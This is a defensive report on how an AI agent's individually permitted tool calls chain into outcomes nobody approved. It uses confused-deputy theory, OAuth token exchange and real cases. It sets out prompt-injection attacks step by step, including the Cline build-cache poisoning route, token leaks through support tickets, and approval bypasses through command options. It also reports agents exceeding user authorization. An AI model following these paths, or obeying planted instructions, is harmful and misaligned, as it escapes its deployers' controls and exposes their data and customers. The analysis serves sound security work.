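# Exploitable Execution Paths: How an AI Agent's Permitted Actions Combine into Outcomes No One Approved

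## What an agent is permitted to do and what it can bring about

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools in a loop, choosing each call based on what it has read so far. A tool is a function the agent may call, such as reading a file, sending an email or starting a build. Whoever deploys the agent chooses its tools and accounts, which determine what it can do directly. The agent can bring about more than this indirectly, because a permitted step can start another program that has its own permissions. An execution path is a sequence of permitted steps that leads from what the agent can do now to a given outcome. Some paths lead to outcomes nobody would have approved, such as publishing unreviewed software or sending out private data.

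Take an invented software company that runs a release assistant, an agent that helps its engineers prepare new versions. The company has set things up as follows:

- The assistant may read customer support tickets.
- It may edit any branch of the code repository (a branch is a parallel copy of the code) except the main one.
- It may start the test pipeline, a service that builds a branch and runs its tests.
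- The pipeline takes its commands from the branch and runs them under an identity of its own, `ci-test`.
- `ci-test` may exchange its access token for one that belongs to another identity, `build-publisher`, which can upload packages to customers.
- The company handbook and the assistant's instructions say that a release manager must approve every release. The package registry, which receives the uploads, does not check whether anyone has.

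Each of these permissions was granted deliberately and for a sensible reason. The assistant reads tickets to learn about bugs, writes to branches to submit fixes, and runs tests to check them. Engineers want the test commands in the branch so that they can change the tests along with the code. Together, the permissions let the assistant publish software, because it can write the commands that `ci-test` runs, and `ci-test` can obtain the rights of `build-publisher`. Nobody at the company approved this or would say that the assistant may publish, and it is not on the registry's access list.

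### Tools, credentials and the Model Context Protocol

A language model only produces text, so something else has to act on it. In the usual arrangement, described in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a host program gives the model a list of tool definitions, and the model writes a structured call containing a tool's name and its arguments. The host executes the call and adds the result to the text from which the model chooses its next step. The host is therefore the natural place to inspect or refuse a call. However, *AGATE* (2026), a proposal for a runtime defense of this kind, notes that a check on tool calls covers the proposed call, while later processes and remote services can produce effects that the check cannot detect. In the release assistant's case, the call contains little more than an instruction to test a branch,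 and the effects that matter occur later on another machine.

A credential is a secret, such as a password, key or access token, sent with a request so that the receiving service can identify the requester. The model doesn't have to hold the credential; the host or the tool often does. Authentication establishes the requester's identity, and authorization determines whether that identity may take the requested action. Surapani and colleagues stress that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the delegated authority for a specific request.

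The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to tools. A server offers tools, and a client inside the agent's application requests the list and calls tools by name. Model Context Protocol (2026) put downloads of its main software libraries at close to half a billion a month. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them automatically. It says that a human SHOULD always be able to deny a call, which is a strong recommendation but not a requirement (MUST). It does require access control on the server, but whoever runs the server decides what to allow. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), every request is self-contained, so the protocol does not give a server any record of what the agent has just read or done elsewhere.

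### Permission and reach

A permission is an action a system will carry out when the agent asks for it directly. An agent's reach is everything it can bring about through its permissions, including through other programs and identities. The distinction comes from Mark Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), on how to combine programs that do not trust one another. Miller calls reach "authority", but this report uses "reach" because writing on agents often uses "authority" to mean what someone has a right to do.

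In Miller's example, Alice and Bob are programs. Alice has permission to write directly to `/etc/passwd`, the file that lists the accounts on a Unix computer. Bob has no such permission, but he may send messages to Alice, and she writes any text he requests into the file. Bob can therefore change the file, though no access list shows it. His authority comes partly from the arrangement of permissions and partly from how Alice behaves. An earlier paper, *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003), argued that authority is what matters both for getting programs to cooperate and for limiting the damage they can do.

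The same permission can also look different from different parts of a system. Miller writes that "permission is relative to a frame of reference" while "authority is invariant." In the repository's settings, the release assistant's right to edit a branch lets it change some text files. In the pipeline, the same right lets it choose what `ci-test` executes. An administrator who reviews only the repository has no reason to object.

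So how could the company find out whether its assistant can publish? Miller goes through the options in general form, for a policy that must never let Bob get at some object, Carol:

- Looking up Bob's current permissions is trivial, and unsafe. It can come back clean when Bob has an indirect way to Carol.
- Working out exactly what Bob will be able to bring about, his eventual authority (EA), would settle the matter, but it depends on the behavior of every program along the way and is intractable.
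- One can instead compute a larger set that is sure to contain EA. The easy one uses only the arrangement of permissions (TA) and in effect assumes that every program will pass along whatever it can.
- A tighter set also takes into account the known behavior of some of the programs (BA).

The sets are nested, with EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA. If Bob's access to Carol is missing from either BA or TA, it is also missing from EA, but its presence in either shows only that it may be in EA. TA produces many false alarms, and Miller prefers BA as the smallest set that is both safe and feasible to compute.

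For the release assistant, the permission lookup gives the wrong answer and TA gives the right warning. BA shows where the company can intervene. If the pipeline ran a fixed set of commands that the assistant could not edit, the assistant's branches would no longer decide what `ci-test` does, and that path would close without any change to the assistant's own permissions. The model's behavior is a much poorer basis for tightening the bound, because it depends on whatever text the model reads. A careful estimate therefore assumes that the agent may take any permitted step, and rules out outcomes based on how the ordinary programs around it behave.

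Miller's definitions are informal. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal ones and works out how the different bounds relate, but only for a small object-oriented calculus, which is far simpler than a company's repositories, pipelines and cloud accounts. Miller also excludes covert channels, where programs signal to each other by means the system's rules do not provide for, so reach in this sense covers only what the rules openly allow.

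### The confused deputy and ambient authority

The pipeline in the invented case has a well-known precedent. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Any customer could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. Norm Hardy and his colleagues had also made the compiler collect statistics on how people used the programming language, in a file called (SYSX)STAT. To let it write there, they gave it a "home files license", which allowed it to write to files in its own directory. That directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A customer who had learned that name gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler requested write access to (SYSX)BILL. Because the compiler had the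 license, the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy then shows why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler cannot refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, because customers have good reasons to write elsewhere. It cannot refuse all writes to SYSX, because someone with legitimate access might request one. It could refuse (SYSX)BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and a list of forbidden files would need updating whenever someone added another. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written. It became wrong when somebody granted the compiler its license, and to notice this, the programmers would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

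He says the problem is that the compiler "serves two masters". It has rights from both the customer who runs it and its license, but no way to specify which to use for which file. A confused deputy is a program that, like this compiler, can be led to use its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them.

The compiler could be confused because it relied on ambient authority, under which a program need only name an object and an operation, and the system supplies whatever rights the program's identity has. Miller and Shapiro illustrate this with two Unix commands that both copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the copying program receives two names and must open the files itself, so it has to run with access to every file the user might have named. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens the two files first and hands the open connections to the program. The program needs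 no other access to do the job, although on today's systems it still runs with the user's full rights. An open connection like this is a capability, which is a reference that identifies an object and carries the right to use it. If the customer had been required to hand over a capability for the output file, the attempt to write to the billing records would have failed, because the customer had no capability for that file.

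Hardy's employer, Key Logic, had built an operating system on capabilities, so he was not a neutral judge of them as a remedy. His diagnosis does not depend on that remedy, and the same concern appears in the current Model Context Protocol guidance for servers that keep data between calls, such as a shopping cart. In that guidance, the cart's identifier is "a name, not a capability", and the server should check on every call whether the caller may use it.

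The release assistant's company has two deputies in a row, the assistant and the pipeline. The assistant is a deputy because it reads text from customers who have no access to the repository and acts with rights that they lack. The pipeline is a deputy like the compiler, because it runs commands that someone else wrote, using the rights of `ci-test`. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the condition formally, with R as the set of permitted pairs of subject and resource. A confused deputy occurs when an agent accesses a target because (agent, target) ∈ R, even though (user, target) ∉ R. In the paper's example, an employee who may not open the personnel database asks an agent that can open it to "show me all employee salaries".

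Common software for building agents does little to prevent this by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audits the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, three widely known packages for giving models tools. All three let a developer decide which tools the model gets, but none checked by default whether the specific values in a call, such as the account to pay, were authorized. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain's default code carried out a call that switched a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. The account number was validly formatted, so a format check would not have stopped the call. The audit covers only the defaults in particular versions. Developers can add their own checks, and a remote service may have some too.

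### What makes an outcome unapproved

An outcome is unapproved when nobody entitled to decide on it has agreed to it, either for this occasion or for cases of its kind. An agent can therefore act within its permissions and still produce an unapproved outcome. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, describes the confused deputy this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Approving each step is also not the same as approving the whole. *AGATE* observes that in attacks spread over several operations, each operation can be legitimate, and whether the combination crosses a protected boundary depends on the operations' order, arguments and authorization.

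An outcome can also be unapproved without being harmful. If the release assistant publishes a flawless fix without the release manager's consent, customers benefit, but the outcome is still unapproved.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says that an agent should infer helpful steps but "should not invent new authority". It acknowledges that this line is hard to draw because useful tasks often rest on ambiguous requests. For example, an engineer who tells the assistant to "get this fix to the customer" may or may not mean "publish it". The handbook answers that question here, but many real requests come with no handbook.

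### Three ways a path comes to be taken

Outsiders can steer an agent by prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve the candidate. He argues that a language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, and only predicts what comes next from the text it has. He therefore calls such models "inherently confusable" deputies and doubts that the problem will ever be fully fixed, whereas Hardy's compiler could in principle be repaired.

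Something close to the release assistant's case happened at Cline, a maker of AI coding tools. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says that in December 2025 the company set an agent to sort bug reports on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run shell commands. The agent had read-only access to the code, but its workflow shared a file cache with the nightly release workflow, which had access to the publishing credentials. An attacker could have hidden instructions in a report's title that led the agent to run the attacker's code, and that code could have planted files in the cache for the release workflow to execute.

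The researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026. Cline acted only after he made it public on February 9, and then deleted the wrong token while replacing its credentials. On February 17, someone used the still-active token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed an unrelated, harmless program. That version was available for about eight hours. The post-mortem explains how an attacker could have reached the credentials, but not who took the token or when, so it is stronger evidence that the path existed than that someone followed all of it.

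A user can also steer an agent through a series of requests that each look reasonable. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of whether models that refuse harmful requests in text also refrain from harmful tool calls, gives the example of a model that queries a list of patients and a medication database separately. Neither query is forbidden, but together they yield restricted information. At the invented company, an engineer with no right to publish might ask the assistant to adjust the test commands, run them, then adjust them again. The engineer may just be in a hurry, with no hostile intent.

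Finally, the agent may take the path itself while pursuing its task. Suppose a ticket demands a fix today, the release manager is away, and the assistant finds that the pipeline can access a publishing token. No one has told it to use the token. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents exceeded what the user had authorized in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model and the software around it. Agents that finished the task had not necessarily stayed within their authorization, and some overstepped and still failed. These figures count overstepping in general, so they give little indication of how often agents follow long paths across several identities, but they do suggest that an agent can take such a path without an attacker.

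All of these can look alike to the systems that grant the permissions, because the same calls arrive with the same credentials. Mellafe Zuvic notes that a check on the call itself works the same way whether injected text or tampering with the model led to the call. A filter that removed every hidden instruction from customer tickets would not address the cases of the hurried engineer or the assistant that finds the token unprompted.

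Each tool along an exploitable execution path can do exactly what its documentation promises. Miller and Shapiro noted the same of ordinary desktop programs, which could read and sell a user's email while the operating system worked as specified. A bug is a different problem, because the tool departs from its specification and its maker can repair it. A malicious tool is different too, because its author means harm and the remedy is to remove it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* covers both servers that carry a hostile payload and faults in legitimate servers that could destroy a user's data.

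A single incident can still fall into more than one category. The model reads each tool's description as text, so a malicious tool's description can contain a prompt injection that makes the agent carry out the rest of the attack with legitimate tools. Removing the malicious tool removes the injected instruction, but the agent could still make the same calls to the legitimate tools.

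## How harmless tool calls combine into harm

Legitimate tool calls can combine to cause harm in at least five ways. An agent can carry data from one tool to another, change the state of a system step by step, or write something that another program later runs. It can also run an approved command with an option that makes it do something else, or repeat a small action until the total effect is large. Real incidents often mix these, but they are worth examining separately because a reviewer would need a different fact to notice each one.

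### Data flow

The simplest combination is a call that reads something private followed by one that puts it where an outsider can see it. TrendAI, a security company, demonstrated this on a simulated support desk in *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*. Its agent read customers' tickets from a database and posted replies to a comments table, which customers could see on the support page. The same database held a table of authentication tokens and keys that the agent's account could read but customers could not. The researchers filed a ticket containing a request for the tokens, worded like an internal procedure. The agent read the ticket, as its job required, then queried the tokens table and wrote every token into a comment, where whoever had filed the ticket could read them.

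The harm occurs only at the second query. Reading the tokens leaks nothing as long as they stay with the agent, and posting comments is part of the agent's job. To block the comment, a check would have to detect that its text came from the tokens table and that customers can read it. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Park goes through the defenses a careful company would already have, none of which helps. The web filter receives what looks like an ordinary support ticket. The database's access rules control which tables the agent may access, but not what happens to the contents afterwards. The audit log shows routine activity from the agent's own account.

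The leak in this demonstration also depended on an ordinary bug, so Park's description of it as staying within the agent's privileges is not quite right. The agent reached the database through an MCP server advertised as read-only. The server opened a read-only transaction around each query, but the text of a query could close that transaction and start an unrestricted one. Researchers had disclosed the bug in August 2025, but the faulty package, which had more than 100,000 downloads, stayed available until TrendAI reported it to the distributor in January 2026.

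Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term prompt injection, had by then given a general condition for leaks of this kind. According to Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

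Untrusted content lets the attacker steer the agent, private data gives the attacker something to steal, and the outward channel sends that data to the attacker. An attacker who can only plant text needs all three to steal anything. The channel is the hardest to rule out, because almost anything can serve as one. Willison lists tools that call a web service, load an image or show the user a link to click. At the simulated support desk, the channel was a write to a database.

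A single package can also meet all three conditions. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) summarizes a demonstration by the security company General Analysis that, unlike TrendAI's, needed no bug. A developer asks the coding assistant Cursor to list the latest support tickets. Cursor connects to the database, hosted on Supabase, through an account with broad read and write access. One ticket contains instructions to read a table of integration tokens and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. Supabase's MCP server is enough for every step.

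In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase acknowledges that this can happen and says no customer had reported losing data this way. Both leaks are therefore demonstrations rather than known thefts. The company had tried wrapping query results in warnings not to follow commands found in the results, and had experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

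A read-only mode works better because it stops the agent from leaking data by writing it to the database. Supabase now recommends this mode by default and runs the queries as a database user without write permission, so the protection does not depend on a wrapper that a query can close. But the agent still reads private data and planted text, and it can leak that data through a second tool that sends email or fetches web pages. Supabase says prompt injection remains its main concern in read-only mode.

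An agent that meets all three conditions of the trifecta will not leak data every time, since the model may ignore the planted text. As a test, the trifecta also covers only theft by an outsider, not leaks in general. For example, a customer might ask in good faith why an integration keeps failing, and the agent might paste the relevant token into its public reply. The data flow is the same as in a theft, even though nobody planted anything. Checking that flow requires tracking where the text came from, regardless of why the agent sent it.

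### State change

A combination can do damage without any data leaving. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *STAC*, a method for chaining tool calls that each look harmless, give an example in which a user asks an agent for three bits of housekeeping:

| Request | What the agent does | Copies of the document left |
|---|---|---|
| Compress a patent application to save space | Creates an 850 KB ZIP archive from the 3.2 MB file | Two |
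| Delete the original, since the archive has everything | Deletes the file | One, inside the archive |
| Free up disk space by deleting all ZIP files | Deletes every ZIP file | None |

The agent is allowed to compress and delete files, so each call is within its permissions. The third call destroys the document because the agent's earlier calls left the archive as the only copy. The same call would be harmless if every archive in the folder duplicated another file. A permission check cannot distinguish these cases because it only compares the call with a list of allowed actions and does not examine the folder's contents.

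Asking the user to confirm bulk deletions would not help here, because the user is the attacker and has already told the agent that ZIP files are mostly temporary downloads. Even a check with a full record of the earlier calls would have to detect that the archive and the deleted file are the same document, although they differ in name, size and format.

Li and colleagues assumed a malicious user in all 483 chains they generated for their experiments, but the ZIP sequence doesn't require one. One employee could ask the agent to compress the files in March, another could ask it to delete the duplicates in April, and a third could ask it to free up disk space in May. Each request would be sensible, but none of the three employees would have wanted the result.

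Some harmful state changes are easier to spot. In another of TrendAI's demonstrations, a ticket led a support agent to switch on the database's own encryption functions and overwrite every customer's email address with text that only the attacker could decrypt. The agent then gave the ticket a priority, which was its only assigned task. Its account had permission to update customer records, so the database allowed the change. But a single statement overwrote the addresses, and anyone who compared it with the agent's task would have objected. None of the calls in the ZIP example stands out this way, because each one is what the user has just asked for.

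### Writing what another program later runs

An agent that has no permission to run a program may still be able to change what the program does by editing a build file, test script or configuration file that the program loads. The release assistant can publish this way because the editing tool handles the file only as text, while the program follows it as instructions.

The flaw at Cline had the same form, because the bug-sorting agent shared a cache with the workflow that published nightly test versions. Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* (2026) how files could pass from one to the other. GitHub keeps a cache so that a workflow does not have to download the same software libraries at every run. Any workflow on the main branch can read the cache and add to it, even one that nobody has set up to use it. The attack would have gone as follows:

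1. The attacker files a bug report whose title tells the agent to install a helper package. The title goes straight into the agent's prompt.
2. The agent installs the package. A script inside it runs during installation, so the model has no chance to inspect the script first.
3. The script fills the cache with junk. It cannot overwrite existing entries, but since November 2025 GitHub has discarded the least recently used ones as soon as a cache exceeds 10 GB.
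4. The script stores altered libraries under the names that have become free.
5. At about 2 a.m. UTC the nightly workflow loads those libraries and runs them, with the publishing tokens within reach.

A review of the agent's permissions would have found little. Cline had given it neither the publishing tokens nor write access to the code, restrictions that, as Willison (2026) notes, would normally have limited the damage from a prompt injection. The agent's only visible action was installing a package, which developers do routinely. The harm would appear hours later, in a nightly workflow that did not involve the agent and loaded libraries as usual. To object at the second step, a reviewer would have to know which other programs read the cache and what rights they have.

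The nightly tokens, meant for publishing test versions, could also publish regular versions to all users. This was possible because two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension issue tokens to a publisher rather than for a single product, and Cline's command-line tool used one package for both nightly and regular versions.

Khan tested the injection on a copy of the repository, and the agent ran his package every time. He also found nightly runs from January 31 to February 3, 2026 that had failed in a way characteristic of a cache-tampering tool he had published. On February 10 he received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working tokens. So somebody probably tampered with the cache, but Khan says it is unclear whether they got in through the agent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* likewise lists the route only as reported.

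Khan points out that every technique in the chain was already well known. The agent made it easier to get in, because an attacker who previously would have had to contribute code or compromise a maintainer now only had to file a bug report. The AI Now Institute recommends more broadly against any agent that reads untrusted data if it can reach configuration files, or if an automated pipeline consumes its output without sanitizing it. The pipeline condition covers many agents, including some that only write and don't execute anything.

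### Approved commands with unapproved options

Coding agents usually run some commands without asking for approval. The developer lists commands that seem safe, such as `find`, `grep` and `git`, and the host runs any command whose name is on the list. But options can change what a command does. For example, `find` normally lists the files that match a description, but with the option `-delete` it deletes them.

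In October 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits reported in *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* that it had used such options to get past human approval in three popular agents, with a single prompt in each case. RCE, or remote code execution, means running code of the attacker's choice on someone else's machine. The firm could not yet name the products because their makers were still working on the problem.

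One of the agents could run a project's tests without approval. The test program has an option that runs the tests through another program that the caller chooses, and the researchers used this option to start programs that were not on the list.

The makers of another agent filtered out the well-known command options that start other programs, and the agent had to ask a person before it created a file. The researchers looked for approved commands that the filter did not cover and found two. One had an option to save its output as a file. The other, a search program, had an option to run a helper program on each file before searching it. Used together, the first command created a file and the second executed it.

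The last agent gave the model a search tool with a field for the search term, instead of letting it write commands. The tool copied the term into a command line, where the program treated a term that looked like an option as one. Many command-line programs treat everything after a double hyphen as plain data, so the tool can prevent this by putting a double hyphen before the model's text.

When a single call does the harm, as with the test program, a check on each call could in principle catch it, but the check would have to read the whole call and know what every option of every listed command does. Trail of Bits thinks this is impractical because there are hundreds of options, and blocking all of them would make the commands useless. It regards lists of safe commands as fundamentally flawed unless the agent also runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a command can affect.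 The researchers also used one call to create a file and another to execute it. Even a perfect reading of each call might not have caught this, because what the second call did depended on what the first had written.

In Mellafe Zuvic's mock payment call, the tool performed the action it was named for, but with the wrong account number. Here the command does something its name does not suggest.

### Accumulation

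A limit on each action does not limit the total. Suppose the invented software company also lets its assistant give customers credits of up to $50, but requires a manager's consent before any customer receives more than $500 in a month. The assistant gives one customer twelve credits of $45 that month, and each passes the $50 check. The twelfth credit looks exactly like the others, but it raises the total from $495 to $540, which requires a manager's consent.

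A limit of $250 per conversation would not fix this. If the customer writes in on three different days and receives four credits each time, each conversation stays under the limit at $180. The company's rule applies to each customer's monthly total, so the check has to use that total.

The total can also grow faster than the number of actions. A model typically reads the whole conversation again at every turn, and its provider charges for each token, a word or piece of a word. *Persistent Billable State* (2026), which deals with attacks that run up an agent's bill, evaluates a strict setting with limits of 8,000 tokens per turn and 20,000 per session. Take a conversation that starts at 2,000 tokens and gains 1,500 with every tool result. The first five turns use

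2,000 + 3,500 + 5,000 + 6,500 + 8,000 = 25,000 tokens.

No turn exceeds 8,000 tokens, yet the session goes 5,000 over its limit. In general, if the conversation starts at *a* tokens and grows by *b* each turn, *n* turns use a total of *na* + *bn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. Doubling the number of turns more than doubles the total. *Agentic Security* (2026), which covers agents that test computer systems for weaknesses, recommends setting a limit per call, a ceiling per session and a cap on the number of turns, because staying within one of these limits doesn't guarantee staying within the others.

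The timing of a check also matters. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogs 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, tested a gateway that records the cost of a call only after the call returns. The gateway could block the next call but not the one that crossed the limit, so the average overshoot equaled the cost of that call. A late check is tolerable when the bill is measured in fractions of a cent, but an agent may be unable to take back a payment or an email, so the check has to happen before either is sent.

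### Older attacks that used only valid steps

Security engineers met this problem long before language models. Banks keep the keys that protect customers' PINs in security modules, tamper-resistant computers that accept a fixed set of commands and are supposed to keep the keys secret even from the bank's staff. *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems* (Bond and Anderson, 2001) showed that a bank's programmer could defeat one widely used module by giving it valid commands in an unexpected sequence.

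The module made each cash machine's key from two shares, which different people carried to the machine. One command generated a share and gave the programmer an encrypted copy. Another combined two encrypted shares by exclusive-or, written ⊕, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 wherever they match. The designers expected two different shares, K₁ and K₂. A programmer who supplied the same share twice got

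K₁ ⊕ K₁ = 0,

a key of all zeros, whose value is no secret. A further command would encrypt the bank's PIN key under this key. The programmer could then decrypt the PIN key on another computer and work out any customer's PIN.

Bond and Anderson found that attack by inspection and another with a program. The program listed the transformations that the commands allowed, computed their closure (everything obtainable by applying them repeatedly), and searched it for undesirable results. The second attack worked because the module did not distinguish the PIN key from an ordinary cash machine's key. A PIN was in effect the customer's account number encrypted under the PIN key. A programmer could therefore enter an account number as if it were a communications key, have the module encrypt it under the PIN key, and receive the PIN.

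Each of the module's commands worked as documented, as an agent's tools do, and the danger came from combining them. But the module had a few dozen commands with exact definitions, so a program could work through the combinations. Many agent tools accept free text or run arbitrary code, so any list of what they can do will be incomplete or very coarse. The bank's programmer also chose every command, while someone who plants text for an agent to read can only make a sequence more likely. And because an agent chooses its steps based on text, it may arrive at a harmful sequence with no attacker involved.

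Park prefers a comparison with return-oriented programming, which Shacham (2007) introduced in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*. Operating systems had begun to ensure that no part of a program's memory was both writable and executable, so that attackers could not insert code and run it. Shacham instead used code that was already there, and Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues emphasize in *Return-Oriented Programming* that the attacker injects none. He searched the standard C library, which nearly every Unix program loads, for sequences of two or three instructions that end in a return instruction. The processor reads the address to return to from an area of memory called the stack, so an attacker who controls the stack can chain the sequences together. Shacham showed that such chains can perform any computation.

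In Park's version, the agent's approved tools take the place of the instruction sequences, and the planted text strings them together. The comparison is right that neither keeping out foreign code nor vetting each tool helps. But it understates the problem, because Shacham's attacker first needs a bug that diverts the program from its normal course, whereas an agent normally chooses its next step based on whatever it has just read.

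In another way the comparison is too pessimistic. Many of Shacham's sequences were in the library by accident, because the processor can start reading in the middle of an instruction, much as one can find "dress" in "address". Removing functions from the library therefore did not get rid of them. But people choose an agent's tools and can remove them, so a short list of narrow tools may leave no path to a given outcome. Much of this advantage disappears if the list includes a command line, which lets the agent run many other programs.

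### What a reviewer would need to know

A reviewer who sees one call at a time usually lacks some fact about where data came from, what earlier calls did or what happens next. With command options, the reviewer can see the call but can't easily tell its effect from the command's name.

| Way of combining | Example | Fact the reviewer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Data flow | An agent copies tokens into a support ticket | Where the text came from, and who can read its destination |
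| State change | An agent deletes all ZIP files | What earlier steps left behind, such as an archive that holds the only copy |
| Writing what another program later runs | A script puts altered libraries in Cline's cache | Which programs will load the files, and with what rights |
| Arguments | An approved test command starts an unapproved program | What each option makes the command do |
| Accumulation | An agent grants twelve credits of $45 | The running total for the customer and month, before the next credit goes out |

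## How an agent comes to act under another identity

Systems grant permissions to identities, so what a request can do depends on the identity it arrives under. A hop is a step after which actions run under a different identity. What an agent does under its own identity is direct, or zero hops away. The invented release assistant needs two hops to publish software:

| Step | Identity that acts | Hops so far |
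|---|---|---|
| Change the test commands on a branch | `release-assistant` | 0 |
| Start the test pipeline | `release-assistant` | 0 |
| Run the commands from the branch | `ci-test` | 1 |
| Exchange a token for one that belongs to `build-publisher` | `ci-test` | 1 |
| Upload a package to customers | `build-publisher` | 2 |

The assistant's own permissions apply only to the first two steps. If the company configured the registry to reject all uploads from the assistant, this upload would still go through because it arrives under the name `build-publisher`.

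Engineers build hops between identities into systems on purpose. A pipeline needs an identity it can use when no engineer is logged in, and a short-lived token for one service is safer to pass around than a password that works for every service.

### A token exchange, step by step

OAuth is a widely used framework that uses access tokens to give one program limited access to another. *RFC 8693*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, adds token exchange, a way to trade one token for another. Typically, a service has received a token from a user's program and needs a different one to call a second service for that user.

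Suppose that Dana, an engineer at the invented company, asks the release assistant for release notes, and the assistant leaves the reading of support tickets to a sub-agent called `notes-writer`. The sub-agent receives a token that identifies Dana as the user and the assistant as the party acting for her. The ticket service does not accept that token, so the software around the sub-agent sends a request to the authorization server, which issues the company's tokens. The request contains:

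- the subject token, which represents the party the requester is acting for, here Dana
- an actor token, which is optional and represents the party that will use the new token, here `notes-writer`
- the audience, meaning the service where the new token should work, here the ticket service
- the scope, meaning the rights it should carry, here reading tickets

The authorization server must validate both tokens, which usually includes checking their signatures and expiry times. It also has to decide whether `notes-writer` may act for Dana at all. The subject token can help with this through a claim called `may_act`, which names a party entitled to act for its subject. If the server agrees to the request, it returns a new token, which might contain:

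```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://tickets.example.com",
  "exp": 1796472000,
  "scope": "tickets.read",
  "sub": "dana@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "notes-writer",
    "act": {
      "sub": "release-assistant"
    }
  }
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the authorization server, and the subject (`sub`) is Dana. The audience (`aud`) and `scope` limit the token to reading tickets at the ticket service, and `exp` is its expiry time. The `act` claims list the actors, with the current one outermost and earlier ones nested inside it.

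Jones and colleagues leave much of the security of a token exchange to whoever runs the authorization server. They don't specify who should trust whom, or require the new token to carry fewer rights than the old one. The server may also accept requests from programs that have not proved their identity, although they warn that anyone who steals a token could then exchange it for others.

The old token normally stays valid after the exchange, so the requester can use both and has more access than before. The new token can also expire later than the old one. In one of the standard's examples, it expires 50 minutes later.

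A request can also ask for more than its author intended. If it lists several scopes and several audiences, it asks for every scope at every audience. A program that needs to read tickets and write to the code repository, and puts both in one request, has asked for four rights:

{read, write} × {tickets, repository}

One of the two extra rights is writing to tickets, where customers may be able to see the text. Two separate requests would avoid this.

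### Delegation and impersonation

The token above expresses delegation, because it names both a subject and an actor. `notes-writer` keeps its own identity, and the ticket service can check that it is acting for Dana. With impersonation, the token names only the subject. If `notes-writer` had sent no actor token and received a token with Dana's name alone, the ticket service could not distinguish the sub-agent's requests from Dana's. Jones and colleagues write that when A impersonates B, "A is B" within the rights the token covers. Impersonation suits older services that recognize only users, but their logs then attribute the agent's actions to the user. If the sub-agent read 4,000 tickets overnight, the log would show Dana reading them.

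The exchange between `ci-test` and `build-publisher` also changes the token's subject. Under the standard, the subject typically stays the same, but an authorization server may map one identity to another. If the new token names only `build-publisher`, the package registry cannot distinguish a test run's upload from one by the real release process. If the token also named `ci-test` as the actor, the registry could reject the upload, since no upload should come from a test run.

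Jones and colleagues require a service to base access decisions only on the top-level claims and the current actor. They call the earlier actors, which are nested further in, "informational only". The ticket service may therefore reject `notes-writer` or Dana, but it may not use the nested claim to reject a request because the release assistant, which reads text from customers, handled it earlier. This rule is defensible for a chain of conventional services that each do a fixed job, but with agents it discards useful information, since something the assistant read may have shaped what `notes-writer` is now requesting.

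The record of earlier actors may also be incomplete. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the token exchange standard permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving or validating a chain over successive exchanges. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds that OAuth's various token formats have no consistent way to represent an actor. Both are drafts that propose a remedy.

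Even a complete record would miss the release assistant's part in the upload. The assistant edits a file, and the pipeline later runs the commands in it. An actor claim records the parties to a token exchange, but the assistant never passes a token to `ci-test`, so the recorded chain would start with `ci-test`.

### Changing roles in a cloud account

Cloud platforms have hops of their own. In Amazon Web Services (AWS), a role is an identity that has permissions but no permanent password or key, and people and programs take it on for a limited time. A role's trust policy lists who may assume it, and its permission policies list what it may do. If the invented company ran its pipeline on AWS, with `ci-test` and `build-publisher` as roles, a role change would go as follows:

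1. A program running as `ci-test` calls AWS's token service and names the role it wants, `build-publisher`.
2. AWS checks the trust policy of `build-publisher` and, in most setups, whether the policies of `ci-test` permit the call.
3. AWS returns temporary credentials, which last an hour by default.
4. The program signs its next requests with these credentials, and AWS judges the requests by the permissions of `build-publisher`.

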